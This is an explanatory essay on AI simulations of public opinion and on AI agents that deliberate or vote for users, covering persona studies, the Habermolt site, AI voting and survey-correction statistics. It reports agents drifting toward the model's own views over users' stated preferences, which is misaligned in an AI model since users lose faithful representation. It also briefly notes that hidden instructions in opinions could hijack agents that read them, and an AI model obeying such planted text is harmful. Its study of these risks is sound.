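The large consultations that AI companies published in 2025 and 2026 also used real people. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. A model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, and its rankings matched people's about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed its rules in response to some of them, after a researcher and an automated system drafted proposals. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched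 what they had meant, and it acknowledged that a process with many automated parts might lack legitimacy. OpenAI says it is still investing in this kind of consultation.

In Anthropic's (2026) survey of 51,993 Americans from YouGov's online panel, only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. An AI company would therefore probably struggle to persuade people that a simulation it had built and run itself could speak for them.

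### Korean personas and two national surveys

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) compared simulated deliberation with a real panel, as Leike had suggested. Their system was simpler than his because they gave language models personas through prompts, without training them on recorded discussions.

The first check was whether the personas started with the population's opinions. The 640 personas, drawn from a collection based on Korean census data, covered every combination of sex, age group, education and region equally, and each had a written life story. The main model, GPT-6 Sol, answered eight questions from two national surveys as each persona, choosing between two positions each time. The table shows five of the questions.

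| Position chosen | Personas | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection before economic growth | 90% | 68% |
| Stricter penalties for environmental harm, not voluntary efforts | 43% | 54% |
| Developing renewable energy before recycling technology | 12% | 51% |
| Flexible work for parents, not a higher cap on parental-leave pay | 100% | 61% |
| Tax benefits for families, not cash support | 11% | 56% |

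Across the demographic groups, the average gap was 29 points. The personas also often got the differences between groups wrong. In 110 comparisons between two groups, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times, with 10 ties. One reversal was on whether to put adapting to climate change ahead of switching to renewable energy. Half of the Koreans with at most a middle-school education chose adaptation, compared with 71 percent of college graduates. Among the personas, the figures were 100 and 96 percent.

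The probabilities GPT-6 Sol assigned to answers were themselves wrong. The average gap per question was 31 points both when the model gave its most likely answer each time, which can by itself make a group look unanimous, and when the researchers sampled answers in proportion to its probabilities. The gap was about as large with the surveys' original questions, which had five to nine options, so the two-option format did not cause it. On three environmental questions in the original format, two personas of the same sex, age, education and region picked the same first and second choices 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people.

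The life stories did not help more than four demographic facts did. The gap was 41 points with no persona, 30 with the four facts and 31 with the full story. Five other models were off by 23 to 31 points. A similar test in English, with American personas and Pew's surveys, produced a gap of 33 points.

### Agents that change sides alone

Jang and colleagues then put the personas in groups of six, with three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every persona read the discussion so far and spoke once. The personas privately chose a position before the discussion and after each round.

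The agents' discussions looked like deliberation. Two other models, used as judges, classified about 70 percent of turns in the first round and 94 percent in the third as responding to a specific earlier point. The average agent gave 2.3 distinct reasons in its first turn and 4.1 by the end. Between 35 and 50 percent of agents changed sides. The share would be 50 percent if every room started evenly divided and ended unanimous.

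To find out whether the discussion had caused these changes, the researchers repeated it as sealed monologues, in which the same agents spoke three times but each saw only its own earlier statements. Across the six models, 39 to 44 percent of agents changed sides in the monologues, compared with 41 to 50 percent in the discussions. In five of the models, the rooms also ended with nearly the same split in both versions. When asked whether the environment should come before growth, an average of 5.7 of GPT-6 Sol's six agents chose the environment in both the monologues and the discussions.

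Inconsistent answering doesn't explain why whole rooms moved to one side. In another control, the agents answered the survey three more times without saying anything in between. About 16 percent of answers changed, but the rooms stayed close to an even split. Generating a few sentences of opinion seems to be enough to cause the shift, with or without anyone else's arguments.

On six of seven questions, the starting positions of GPT-6 Sol's agents made little difference. Rooms that started evenly split or unanimous for either side ended up close together, on the side most personas had chosen in the survey. If Leike's simulated panels behaved the same way, a user who pressed the dispute button would learn little more than from a quick survey of the personas.

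Hearing other agents had some effect in GPT-6 Sol's rooms, changing the final count by about a third of an agent more than rerunning the monologue did. Most of this effect came from the question about penalties, the only one on which the personas were fairly evenly divided. Discussion may matter more when the model doesn't lean strongly to one side.

A single line in the prompt, telling each agent at the start which side it supported, had a much larger effect. The share of agents that changed sides fell from about half to between 0 and 27 percent, depending on the model and on how the researchers had assigned the sides. A researcher could therefore make a simulated public look open-minded or stubborn by choosing the prompt. Readers could not detect this from the quality of the transcripts, because discussions in which no agent changed sides scored at least as well for reasoning, respect and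 responding to others.

### The Shin-Kori nuclear poll

In 2017 a South Korean citizen panel considered whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Supporters pointed to the 1.6 trillion won already spent, while opponents pointed to the 3.8 million people living within 30 kilometres. The 471 panel members answered surveys before receiving any information, after studying materials and hearing presentations, and after a three-day discussion session.

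Undecided members fell from 35.8 percent of the panel at first to 3.3 percent at the end. Over the same period, support for resuming construction rose from about 37 to 57 percent of the whole panel, and support for halting it rose from about 28 to 39 percent. The panel looks more settled than it was if undecided members are left out. Among those who took a side, 57.0 percent wanted to resume at first, 59.3 percent after the study period and 59.2 percent at the end.

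Jang and colleagues built 498 agents from individual records in the first survey, chosen to match the panel's mix of opinion, sex and age. Each agent's profile contained the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the question, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and then discussed the question in 83 groups of six. The table shows the share who wanted to resume construction, among those who took a side.

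| | Before information | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

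All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real panel's recommendation. Some came close to the panel at one stage, but not through a similar shift in opinion. After the information stage, Qwen's support for resuming construction was within about 2 points of the panel's, but only because it had fallen by 28 points while the panel's had risen slightly. Qwen's support then dropped below half during the discussion.

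The agents put groups in the right order more reliably than the 640 personas had. Where two groups of real respondents differed by more than 5 points, the models identified the more supportive group in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. The agents' profiles included party affiliation, which the earlier personas lacked, and that probably helped. The estimated support within each group was still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

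The models' answers might have reflected the famous result rather than a simulation of the panel. All six identified the real recommendation when the researchers asked directly. The researchers reran the poll with an invented plant name, no date, and most of the local place names removed. No model came more than 2 points closer to the real result, so familiarity with the outcome doesn't explain the mismatch. Three models moved further away, GPT-6 Luna by 26 points. For those three, familiarity with the case may have brought the original simulation closer to the real result than it would be on a new question.

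Telling each agent how the real person had answered the first survey brought most of the final results closer to the panel's, and five of the six models then ended with a majority for resuming. But the agents were mostly copying the answers they were told. Of the agents that were told an answer, 30 to 49 percent had just given one that contradicted it, and at least 88 percent of those ended on the side the real person had taken in the first survey.

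The researchers also gave agents an argument against their current position and varied only the label showing its source. With GPT-6 Sol, 93 percent of agents switched sides when the label presented the argument as their own previous statement, 75 percent when there was no label, 34 percent when the label named an expert, and 18 percent when it named another participant. In all six models, fewer agents switched when the argument was labeled as another participant's than when it had no label, even though deliberation is supposed to let people learn from one another's reasons.

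### How far the result reaches

The simulated discussion was much more limited than the real one. Panel members spent three days with experts and moderators and could ask questions, while each agent contributed three short statements. The agents also read the researchers' summaries of each side instead of the materials the panel had studied, and those summaries may account for some of the shift towards halting. Five facts give little information about a person, and no real person could correct each agent, as users can when AI agents deliberate for them.

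The study had no human equivalent of the sealed monologue, such as a matching group of Koreans who read the materials and wrote down their thoughts alone. It is therefore unclear how much of the real panel's change came from hearing other members. Some people may make up their minds mainly by reading and reflecting. The monologue shows that the agents' changes of position are not evidence of deliberation, but it doesn't show that people would have behaved differently.

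This study did not test Leike's full design, which called for fine-tuning the model on recorded discussions and giving it much richer backgrounds. Fine-tuning had mixed results with the Columbia University digital twins, so it might not help here. A fair test would need recordings from many mini-publics, with some held back for comparison with the simulated decisions. Until someone runs such a test, the Korean results are a good reason not to use the simpler version, in which a company writes personas into a prompt and has the model simulate their discussion.

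Jang and colleagues think simulations are more promising as a way to collect reasons and points of view for people to examine. By the end of GPT-6 Sol's discussions, about three quarters of the agents had given reasons for both sides. The organisers of a real mini-public could use the collected arguments to check whether their briefing materials had left out an important one. Inaccurate percentages would do little harm because the panel would still make the decision. Even this use may not require discussion between agents, since the judges rated the reasoning in the sealed monologues at least as highly.

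The surveys recorded people's opinions but not their reasons, so this use could not be tested. Someone with transcripts of a real panel could compare its members' arguments with those from a simulation and see which ones the simulation missed.

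## AI agents that deliberate or vote for their users

In the Korean simulations, people had not chosen the agents that spoke for them and could not correct an agent that misrepresented them. Other researchers want people to appoint their own AI agents, tell the agents their views, and check what the agents do. Such an agent could vote on its user's behalf, or argue the user's case in a discussion that the user has no time to attend.

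### Voting avatars and augmented democracy

Grandi illustrated his 2018 proposal for voting avatars with a story about a citizen called Sylvia. Each morning she receives a list of the day's public votes. On most days she ignores it, and her avatar votes for her. The avatar has learned her views from the votes she casts herself each month, from her emails and social media, and from talking to her after its mistakes. One night she notices that it has suggested voting against extra visas for refugees from Mars. The suggestion came from her having looked at some dubious sources out of curiosity. A five-minute conversation corrects the avatar and helps her work out what she thinks about immigration.

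César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, had a similar idea in January 2018 and called it augmented democracy. *Augmented Democracy* describes a digital twin that would predict how its user would vote on each bill before parliament. Users would choose the prediction algorithm from an open market, switch whenever they liked, and correct the twin when it was wrong. If everyone chose an algorithm that copied the votes of their own member of Congress, the result would be the same as today's. Hidalgo proposed only unofficial experiments with no legal force, because he thought neither the technology nor most people were ready for more.

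Both men were responding to low participation. When Madrid let residents vote online on the renovation of a major square, only 8 percent of those eligible took part. In Chile, a website where citizens can vote on bills before the senate gets a few thousand votes per bill. Hidalgo concluded that people lack time and attention, and that making it easier to vote doesn't give them more of either.

### A test on Brazilian policy preferences

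In 2024 Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo tested the idea on 8,719 choices between pairs of policies, made by 267 volunteers during Brazil's 2022 election. They fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. The models then predicted the other half's choices from facts such as age, education, location and political orientation. The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7 percent of the time and three others about 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

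The researchers compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always prefer policies from Lula's programme and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. For left-wing participants who chose Lula's policies, the rule was right 71 percent of the time, and every model was right at least 80 percent of the time. The models also predicted 65 to 77 percent of choices between two policies of the same candidate, where the rule can't make a prediction. Predicting the more popular policy every time would be a harder benchmark, since predicting the average answer for everyone beat language models in the tests of digital twins.

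These were not yet personal agents like Sylvia's, because the models had no data on the test participants' own choices. Two people with the same demographic facts would have received the same predictions. The predictions were more accurate for left-wing and college-educated participants. They also sometimes depended on which policy came first in the prompt.

The models were better at estimating the whole group's preferences. The researchers scored each policy by how often people chose it. Scores from a random 5 percent of participants, about 13 people, accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in the full group's scores. Adding predicted choices for some of the others raised this to about 75 percent. When the sample was a quarter of the participants, adding predictions gained only 7 to 10 percentage points. The method is therefore promising for extending a very small poll, which doesn't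 require any particular person's agent to be right.

### When an agent counts as a representative

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose judging an agent by its effect on the group. On their definition, an agent represents a person if the group reaches the result it would have reached with that person present. More precisely, the results must be equally good for the participants on average. In a simple form, the shortfall is

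gap = max |*E*(benefit with the people) − *E*(benefit with the agents)|,

where *E* is the expected value and the maximum is over a chosen range of decision procedures and ways of valuing the outcome. A perfect representative has a gap of zero.

An exact copy of a person would meet this standard, but so would an agent that made the same points in different words. Comparing individual statements can also be too lenient, because small errors may grow over several rounds of discussion.

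Under this definition, an agent can get its user's view backwards and still count as a representative. Suppose nine members of a committee of ten support a proposal, and an agent votes on behalf of the tenth. Under majority rule, the proposal passes however the agent votes. A researcher would detect an agent's mistake only by also considering procedures in which one vote can change the result, such as a unanimity rule.

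Jarrett and colleagues tested agents on data from British discussion groups of three to five people. Participants wrote opinions on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a shared statement, the participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The agents replaced people only at the criticism stage and could read the original opinion of the person they replaced. When fine-tuned agents replaced one or all of the members, estimated approval of the final statement fell little or not at all. Models without fine-tuning lowered it significantly.

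These were a model's estimates of approval, since no participant judged the new statements. When another model compared the final statements directly, replacing one person's criticism made about the same difference whichever agent wrote the replacement. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to disregard unusual criticisms. An agent may therefore pass the test partly because the person it replaced would also have had little influence. The researchers intended their agents to simulate decisions, not to replace accountable people.

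### How Habermolt works

In 2026, Low and colleagues put agents of this kind on a public website called Habermolt. Each agent first interviews its user in a chat and saves what it learns in a text document, its memory. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those its memory seems to contain enough information about. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences on behalf of the user, who may not know that the discussion exists. Users can also send their agent to a particular discussion, and the agent then interviews them about that topic first.

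Each agent can read everyone's opinions and propose a statement that the group might agree on. All the agents rank the proposed statements, and a voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and proposed statements at any time, and the site then recalculates the result.

An agent's interview with its user can influence what the agent says. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys give the example of a proposed social media ban for children under 15. A parent may lean towards the ban when the agent asks about children's mental health, but against it when the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

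### The Schulze method

The Schulze method can find a winner even when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose nine agents rank three statements, one calling for a library, one for a park and one for a clinic.

| Agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | library | park | clinic |
| 3 | park | clinic | library |
| 2 | clinic | library | park |

The library beats the park by 6 to 3, the park beats the clinic by 7 to 2, and the clinic beats the library by 5 to 4. The Schulze method also counts indirect victories, which are chains of direct ones, and gives each chain the strength of its weakest victory. The library beats the clinic through the park with a strength of 6, the smaller of 6 and 7. The clinic beats the library directly with a strength of 5, so the library ranks higher. The library also beats the park directly with a strength of 6, while the park beats the library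 through the clinic with a strength of 5, so the library ranks above both and wins.

In this example, the method in effect discards the narrowest majority. If the three groups were the same size, as with Ana, Ben and Cora, all three options would tie. Arrow's theorem still applies. Five of the nine agents prefer the clinic to the library, but the library ranks higher only because of how each compares with the park.

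New statements can arrive on Habermolt at any time, including after agents have ranked the existing ones. The site puts a new statement in the middle of each agent's ranking until the agent next updates that ranking. A new statement therefore starts ahead of any that most agents rank in the bottom half, regardless of its content.

### Opinions that sound alike

By May 2026 Habermolt had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues tested how distinctive the opinions were by comparing the meaning of those in the same discussion, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Average similarity was 0.745 for 766 opinions that agents wrote on their own and 0.649 for 33 written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from agents acting alone began with "Technical safety governance is".

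Agents that users ran outside the site, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the similarity probably isn't specific to one model. Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the agents were partly expressing the model's own view of a topic instead of their users'. In the discussion with the repeated opening, all but one of the agents had what Low and colleagues call a substantial memory, but the threshold was 200 characters, or about two sentences.

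The comparison with interviews is less reliable, because 33 opinions is a small sample and people who choose to discuss a topic may have more distinctive views on it. Similar opinions from agents can also be accurate if their users agree. A more direct test would be to have users write their own opinions before seeing their agents' versions.

### Agreement and usefulness

Low and colleagues also compared Habermolt's winning statements with statements produced in nine other ways, across ten discussions. For each agent, two language models judged whether a statement represented that agent's user better than a baseline statement, which a single model had written from all the opinions. They also rated how concrete each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. The table gives the GPT judge's result first and the Claude judge's second.

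| Source of the statement | Preferred to the baseline | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's agents, Schulze method | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| Same rankings, different voting rule | 57%, 88% | 2.3, 1.6 |
| Single model told to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |
| Single model, baseline | 50%, 50% | 1.8, 1.4 |

Habermolt's statements ranked as the most representative, but they were vague. A score of 2 means a statement recommends a kind of action without naming who should take it. Low and Duys compare the process to a popularity contest in which bland statements win because nobody objects to them. The voting rule made little difference.

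Low and colleagues conclude that a statement can't be both very representative and very concrete, but their GPT and Claude judges gave conflicting results. The GPT judge rated the specific statement as representing most users worse than the baseline did. The Claude judge scored it only 6 points below Habermolt's own statement, which would be a small loss for a more useful proposal. The obvious way to settle this would be to ask the users.

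People could also manipulate the process. Low and Duys warn that someone could enter several agents or give one agent an exaggerated position. Because agents read each other's opinions, an attacker might hide instructions in an opinion. Gudiño-Rosero used data from a British experiment to study such attacks on AI-mediated discussion, including how their success varies with the balance of opinion and the attacker's rhetoric.

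### Few users correct their agents

On Habermolt, only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion had ever revised one, even though the site sends each user a weekly email showing the agent's action that a language model considers most likely to misrepresent them. Some users may have been satisfied with their agents, and others may never have looked. Low and Duys suggest that people don't bother to check when a discussion will have no real consequences, so users might be more careful if the agents cast binding votes.

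Users made few corrections. Several users toned down claims that were too strong, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The agents may have overstated claims partly because the site's instructions told them to state a clear position and avoid hedging. Another user complained about jargon: "I don't even know what this is saying." Rewriting did not always help. When one user objected that Soviet central planning had failed, the agent conceded the point but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user gave up.

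A correction can also update the agent's memory, but it doesn't change what the agent has already said in similar discussions. The more discussions an agent has joined, the more old opinions its user has to find and fix.

### Votes for people who stay away

In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) examined whether AI could vote for people who don't take part. They used American presidential elections and a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, where residents chose local projects for the city to fund. Compared on pairs of options, AI ballots agreed with people's ballots 84.5 percent of the time in the two-candidate elections, but only about 6 percent of the time in the actual Aarau vote.

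The collective results were much closer, with about 70 percent agreement under voting rules designed to represent groups in proportion to their size. Aarau used one of these rules, the method of equal shares, which divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Suppose 100 voters share 100,000 francs, so each controls 1,000. A project that costs 20,000 francs and has 25 supporters can go ahead, and it could still go ahead if AI ballots reduced its supporters to 20.

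Because the collective result can stay much the same despite such errors, it is weak evidence that the agents represented anyone. When the researchers removed 80 percent of the voters, 84 percent of the winning projects stayed the same. Agents could therefore do well on Jarrett and colleagues' definition even if nearly all of them filled in their ballots differently from the people they represented.

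The researchers also removed the ballots of voters who resembled likely abstainers, such as those with little political engagement, and had AI fill them in. This restored more of the full-turnout result than doing the same for randomly chosen voters. But the test required people who had voted, and actual abstainers may want different projects.

Errors about groups are harder to tolerate. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 vote as real respondents to surveys on three American presidential elections. It matched 82 to 85 percent of their votes and was off by at most 3.1 points on the overall result. But it underestimated men's support for the Democrats by 8.5 to 10.6 points and overestimated women's by 3.3 to 8.6 points, which made the gender gap about three times its real size.

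Asking Claude five times made no difference, because it gave the same answer every time for more than 99 percent of voters. Leaving gender out of the 2020 profiles cut the largest gender error by 42 percent without a significant loss of accuracy. Leaving out race had the opposite effect, putting Black voters' support for the Democrats 18.5 points too low. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial community raised the error for Native Americans from 12.4 to 25.8 points, although the sample included only 89 of them. An agent that knows its user's views should depend less on traits like race and gender, but experience with Habermolt suggests that many agents would know very little.

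Agents can also introduce bias when they are free to decide what is good for the user. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compares agents that follow a person's stated preferences with agents that vote for the person's long-term interests. The agents voting for long-term interests agreed more with experts on issues with expert consensus, but on contested issues they tended to move towards the model's own default view. They departed furthest from the stated preferences of conservatives and people on low incomes.

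The direction of a model's bias can be hard to guess. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a model given German voters' policy preferences and priorities recommended the right-wing AfD much more often than an expert-based model did, and rarely recommended the left-wing party Die Linke. An agent that votes automatically would act on the same error without giving the voter a chance to reject it.

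### AI representatives for shareholders

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose trying such agents in company votes first. Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote on their behalf without knowing what they think. Some managers now let investors choose from a list of voting policies, but only 2 percent of eligible investors opted in to a Vanguard pilot. Under the proposal, an AI representative would learn each investor's views and estimate the probability that the investor would support a resolution. The fund would add up these probabilities, weighting each by the investor's share of the fund.

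Seemingly technical choices could decide the result. Suppose one investor owns 60 percent of a fund and has a 40 percent chance of supporting a resolution, while two others own 30 and 10 percent and each have a 90 percent chance. The weighted probability is

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.60,

so the fund would record 60 percent support. If it first turned each probability into a yes or no vote, support would be only 40 percent. Fulay and colleagues allow either method.

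They also suggest that representatives could eventually predict how investors would vote if they had more time and knowledge. That would give the representatives the freedom that led to drift in *From Delegates to Trustees*. To keep investors in control, each representative would explain its votes and let its investor correct it. It is unclear who would be legally responsible for a vote that misrepresented an investor, and investors might pay even less attention once a representative was voting for them.

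Fulay and colleagues did not test the system. Investors currently have so little say that even an imperfect AI representative might give them more influence, provided its votes matched their preferences better than the fund manager's do. A fund could check this by asking a random sample of investors to vote on past resolutions and comparing their answers with the representative's votes and the fund manager's.

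## What adding up simulated people can and cannot correct

An organisation that adds up thousands of simulated answers, as the proposed shareholder system would, relies on their errors cancelling out. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, but an error that the answers share remains no matter how many are added. Adding up answers also doesn't settle how a town should choose when its residents want different things.

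### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

Suppose a model predicts how warmly each resident of a city feels about a planned stadium, on a scale from 0 to 100. It makes two kinds of error. For any one resident it is typically off by 20 points, and these errors are independent, so knowing one is no help in guessing the next. It also rates the stadium 6 points too high for everybody, which is a shared error. With *n* simulated residents, the typical error of the average is

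√(6² + 20²/*n*).

This comes to 7.2 points for 25 residents, 6.03 for 1,000 and 6.01 for 5,000. The first 1,000 residents remove nearly all of the independent error, so the next 4,000 lower the figure by only 0.02 points.

Almost all of the error was probably shared across the digital twins, which would explain why Verasight's average error only moved from 6.8 points to 6.7 between 500 and 5,000 twins. The errors for party groups stayed at about 11 points throughout, and those for racial groups at about 7.5. Census records don't include politics, so the researchers used statistical models to give each twin a party, an ideology and a past vote before the language model answered any questions. Verasight traces around half of the overall error to this step, and every additional twin went through it and picked up the same faults.

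Combining several language models could reduce error if their errors were unrelated. Averaging two models with unrelated errors of 6 points each would give a typical error of about 4.2 points. But when Verasight combined a GPT model with Claude, the error hardly changed, so the two probably shared most of their mistakes.

Researchers can also measure a shared error by estimating how many real people a model is worth. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) start with questions that real people have already answered. They generate a few simulated answers to each, compute a margin of error, and check how often the resulting range includes the real figure. As they add simulated answers, the ranges narrow around the wrong numbers and begin to miss the real ones. They look for the largest number of simulated answers at which the ranges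 still include the real figure as often as intended. That number, after an adjustment, indicates how many real people the model is worth.

On Pew's opinion questions, GPT-4o, the best of eight models, was about as informative as 58 real respondents. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13 points. When the models predicted whether pupils would answer school mathematics questions correctly, they were only as informative as about 20 real pupils or fewer. These models are no longer new, but anyone selling a synthetic sample could run the same test on a current model. The result applies only to new questions that resemble the ones tested.

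### Correcting a model with a small real sample

The way to remove a shared error is to interview a small random sample and subtract the model's average error, as Wang, Hunt and colleagues tried with digital twins. The general method is called prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). It needs a model that can predict both the sample's answers and those of a much larger group.

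Say a model predicts that 62 percent of a country's adults support banning phones in schools. A pollster interviews 500 of them at random, and 53 percent are in favour. For those same 500 people, the model had predicted 61 percent, so it was 8 points too high. The corrected estimate is

62 − (61 − 53) = 54 percent.

The sum can also be written as 53 + (62 − 61). The pollster starts with the interview result and adds one point because, judging by the model, the 500 people happened to be slightly less favourable than the country as a whole. The model's bias cancels out, and the pollster uses its predictions only to estimate how far the sample differs from the country by chance.

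Whether this saves interviews depends on the variance of the estimate. If *Y* is a person's real answer, *f* the model's prediction, *n* the number of interviews and *N* the number of people in the larger group, the variance is

Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n* + Var(*f*)/*N*,

compared with Var(*Y*)/*n* for the interviews alone. When *N* is very large, the second term almost disappears. The method then saves interviews if the model's errors vary less from person to person than the answers themselves do.

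A model can fail this test even if it is usually right. Suppose it predicts yes or no for each person and is correct for 65 in 100. Its errors have a variance of 0.35 − 0.08², or 0.344, while the answers have a variance of 0.53 × 0.47, or 0.249. The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise than the interviews alone. On a question this evenly divided, the model would have to be right for about 75 people in 100 to match the precision of the interviews alone.

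The pollster can avoid this loss by giving the predictions less weight. With a weight of *λ*, the estimate becomes 53 + *λ*(62 − 61), and the best *λ* is the covariance of *Y* and *f* divided by the variance of *f*. In this example, the best *λ* is 0.3.

| How the pollster uses the model | Estimate | Margin of error | As precise as a random sample of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 53% | 4.4 points | 500 |
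| Full correction | 54% | 5.1 points | 360 |
| Correction with a weight of 0.3 | 53.3% | 4.2 points | 550 |

At the best weight, the method saves a fraction *r*² of the interviews, as with digital twins. The correlation *r* is 0.29 here, so the saving is about 8%. But the pollster has to estimate the weight from the same interviews, which adds some error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that the method therefore helps only when the correlation is high enough for the sample size. If the correlation is zero, the method always makes the estimate less accurate.

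Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, notes that survey statisticians have used the same formulas since the 1970s, with predictions from census data instead of machine learning. She also warns about comparisons between groups. Suppose true support for the phone ban is 55 percent among the younger half of adults and 51 percent among the older half. The model predicts 71 percent for the young, which is 16 points too high, and gets the old exactly right. Subtracting the average error of 8 points from both groups gives the correct total of 53 percent, but it puts the young at 63 and the old at 43. The estimated gap is then 20 points instead of the true 4, and interviewing more people would not shrink it. The pollster would have to correct each group separately, using only that group's interviews.

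The method also assumes that the people interviewed represent the population. If supporters are more willing to answer than opponents, the correlation in Meng's identity biases the interview results, and the correction passes that bias on to the model's estimate. For example, correcting even a perfect model of the 1936 electorate with the *Literary Digest*'s postcards would have produced a prediction that Landon would win.

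### How many interviews it saves

The largest of the 2026 tests found small savings. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) applied the method to 83 questions from two American surveys, one on opinions and one on health. They predicted answers from facts such as age, education and occupation, which a Census Bureau file records for more than three million people.

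Statistical models trained on real answers to the same questions improved the surveys' precision as much as adding 7 to 12 percent more respondents would, on average. For language models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the equivalent gain was less than 3 percent. With a 12 percent gain, a poll of 1,000 people could reach the same precision with about 110 fewer interviews. With a 3 percent gain, it would need about 30 fewer. Gains were largest on questions closely tied to people's circumstances. They were about a third for self-rated health and very small for many political and social attitudes.

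Language models did have an advantage on new questions, for which there are no old answers to train on. GPT-5-mini predicted people's self-rated health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 real answers. That could be useful early in a survey, although few new questions are likely to be as predictable as health.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of simulating survey answers about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the estimates were off by 35 to 86 percent of the true value on average, depending on the method. Correcting them with 100 real answers reduced the error to about 5 percent or less. But when the simulated answers were given full weight, the corrected estimates were only as good as estimates from 57 to 68 real answers alone. With the best weight, they were as good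 as estimates from 101 to 107 real answers on average, and 114 in the best case. That weight averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so the corrected estimates came mostly from the real answers.

The researchers also asked how to divide 1,000 real answers between training a model and correcting it. The error was lowest when they used 200 for training and 800 for correction. In the diet survey, applying the same correction to everyone reduced the error for men from 13.9 to 8.7 percent but raised it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent, the kind of distortion that Mozer describes. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) examines the related problem of how to divide a fixed number of interviews among several questions before anyone has answered them.

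*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) compares two other strategies, neither of which uses a statistical correction. In the first, called validate-then-simulate, researchers check a model against people on some questions and then trust it on similar ones. Cui and colleagues tested language models this way on 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but they also found significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. Researchers who checked only the effects that people had shown would have trusted the models too much.

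A highly accurate model can still produce inaccurate estimates. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, a model labelled 90 percent of cases correctly, yet an estimate based on its labels was off by about 30 percent. Its 95 percent confidence intervals included the true value only about 40 percent of the time. This can happen when the model's mistakes are more common in one of the groups researchers want to compare.

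The second strategy, simulate-then-validate, uses the model to pick which ideas to test on people. It is safer because people supply the final evidence, but a model that exaggerates effects will lead researchers to test many that don't exist.

Hullman and colleagues favour statistical correction for firm conclusions but acknowledge that its gains have been modest. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. Better models may raise such figures, but only so far, because many people don't have settled opinions to predict, as Converse found. Hullman and colleagues also ask whether researchers who have interviewed enough people to measure a model's bias still need the model. They probably don't for a single poll question, but the model could still help with a national survey of hundreds of questions,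 because a gain of even a few percent on each one costs little once the predictions exist.

### Three winners from the same residents

A correction can make a percentage more accurate, but it can't determine which of several options to choose. For example, a town of 100 people might have to decide what to do about traffic on its main street.

| Residents | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
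| 40 | ban cars | make it one-way | leave it alone |
| 35 | leave it alone | make it one-way | ban cars |
| 25 | make it one-way | leave it alone | ban cars |

Three companies build perfect proxies for all 100 residents. The first counts first choices and reports that the town wants to ban cars, the option with the most votes at 40. The second holds a runoff between a ban and leaving the street alone. Leaving the street alone wins by 60 to 40 because the 25 people whose first choice was a one-way street prefer it to a ban. The third compares the options in pairs and finds that a one-way street beats a ban by 60 to 40 and beats leaving the street alone by 65 to 35. The Borda count and the Schulze method would also pick the one-way street.

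Checking the proxies against real people would reveal no mistake in any of them, so the council effectively chooses the result when it chooses the company.

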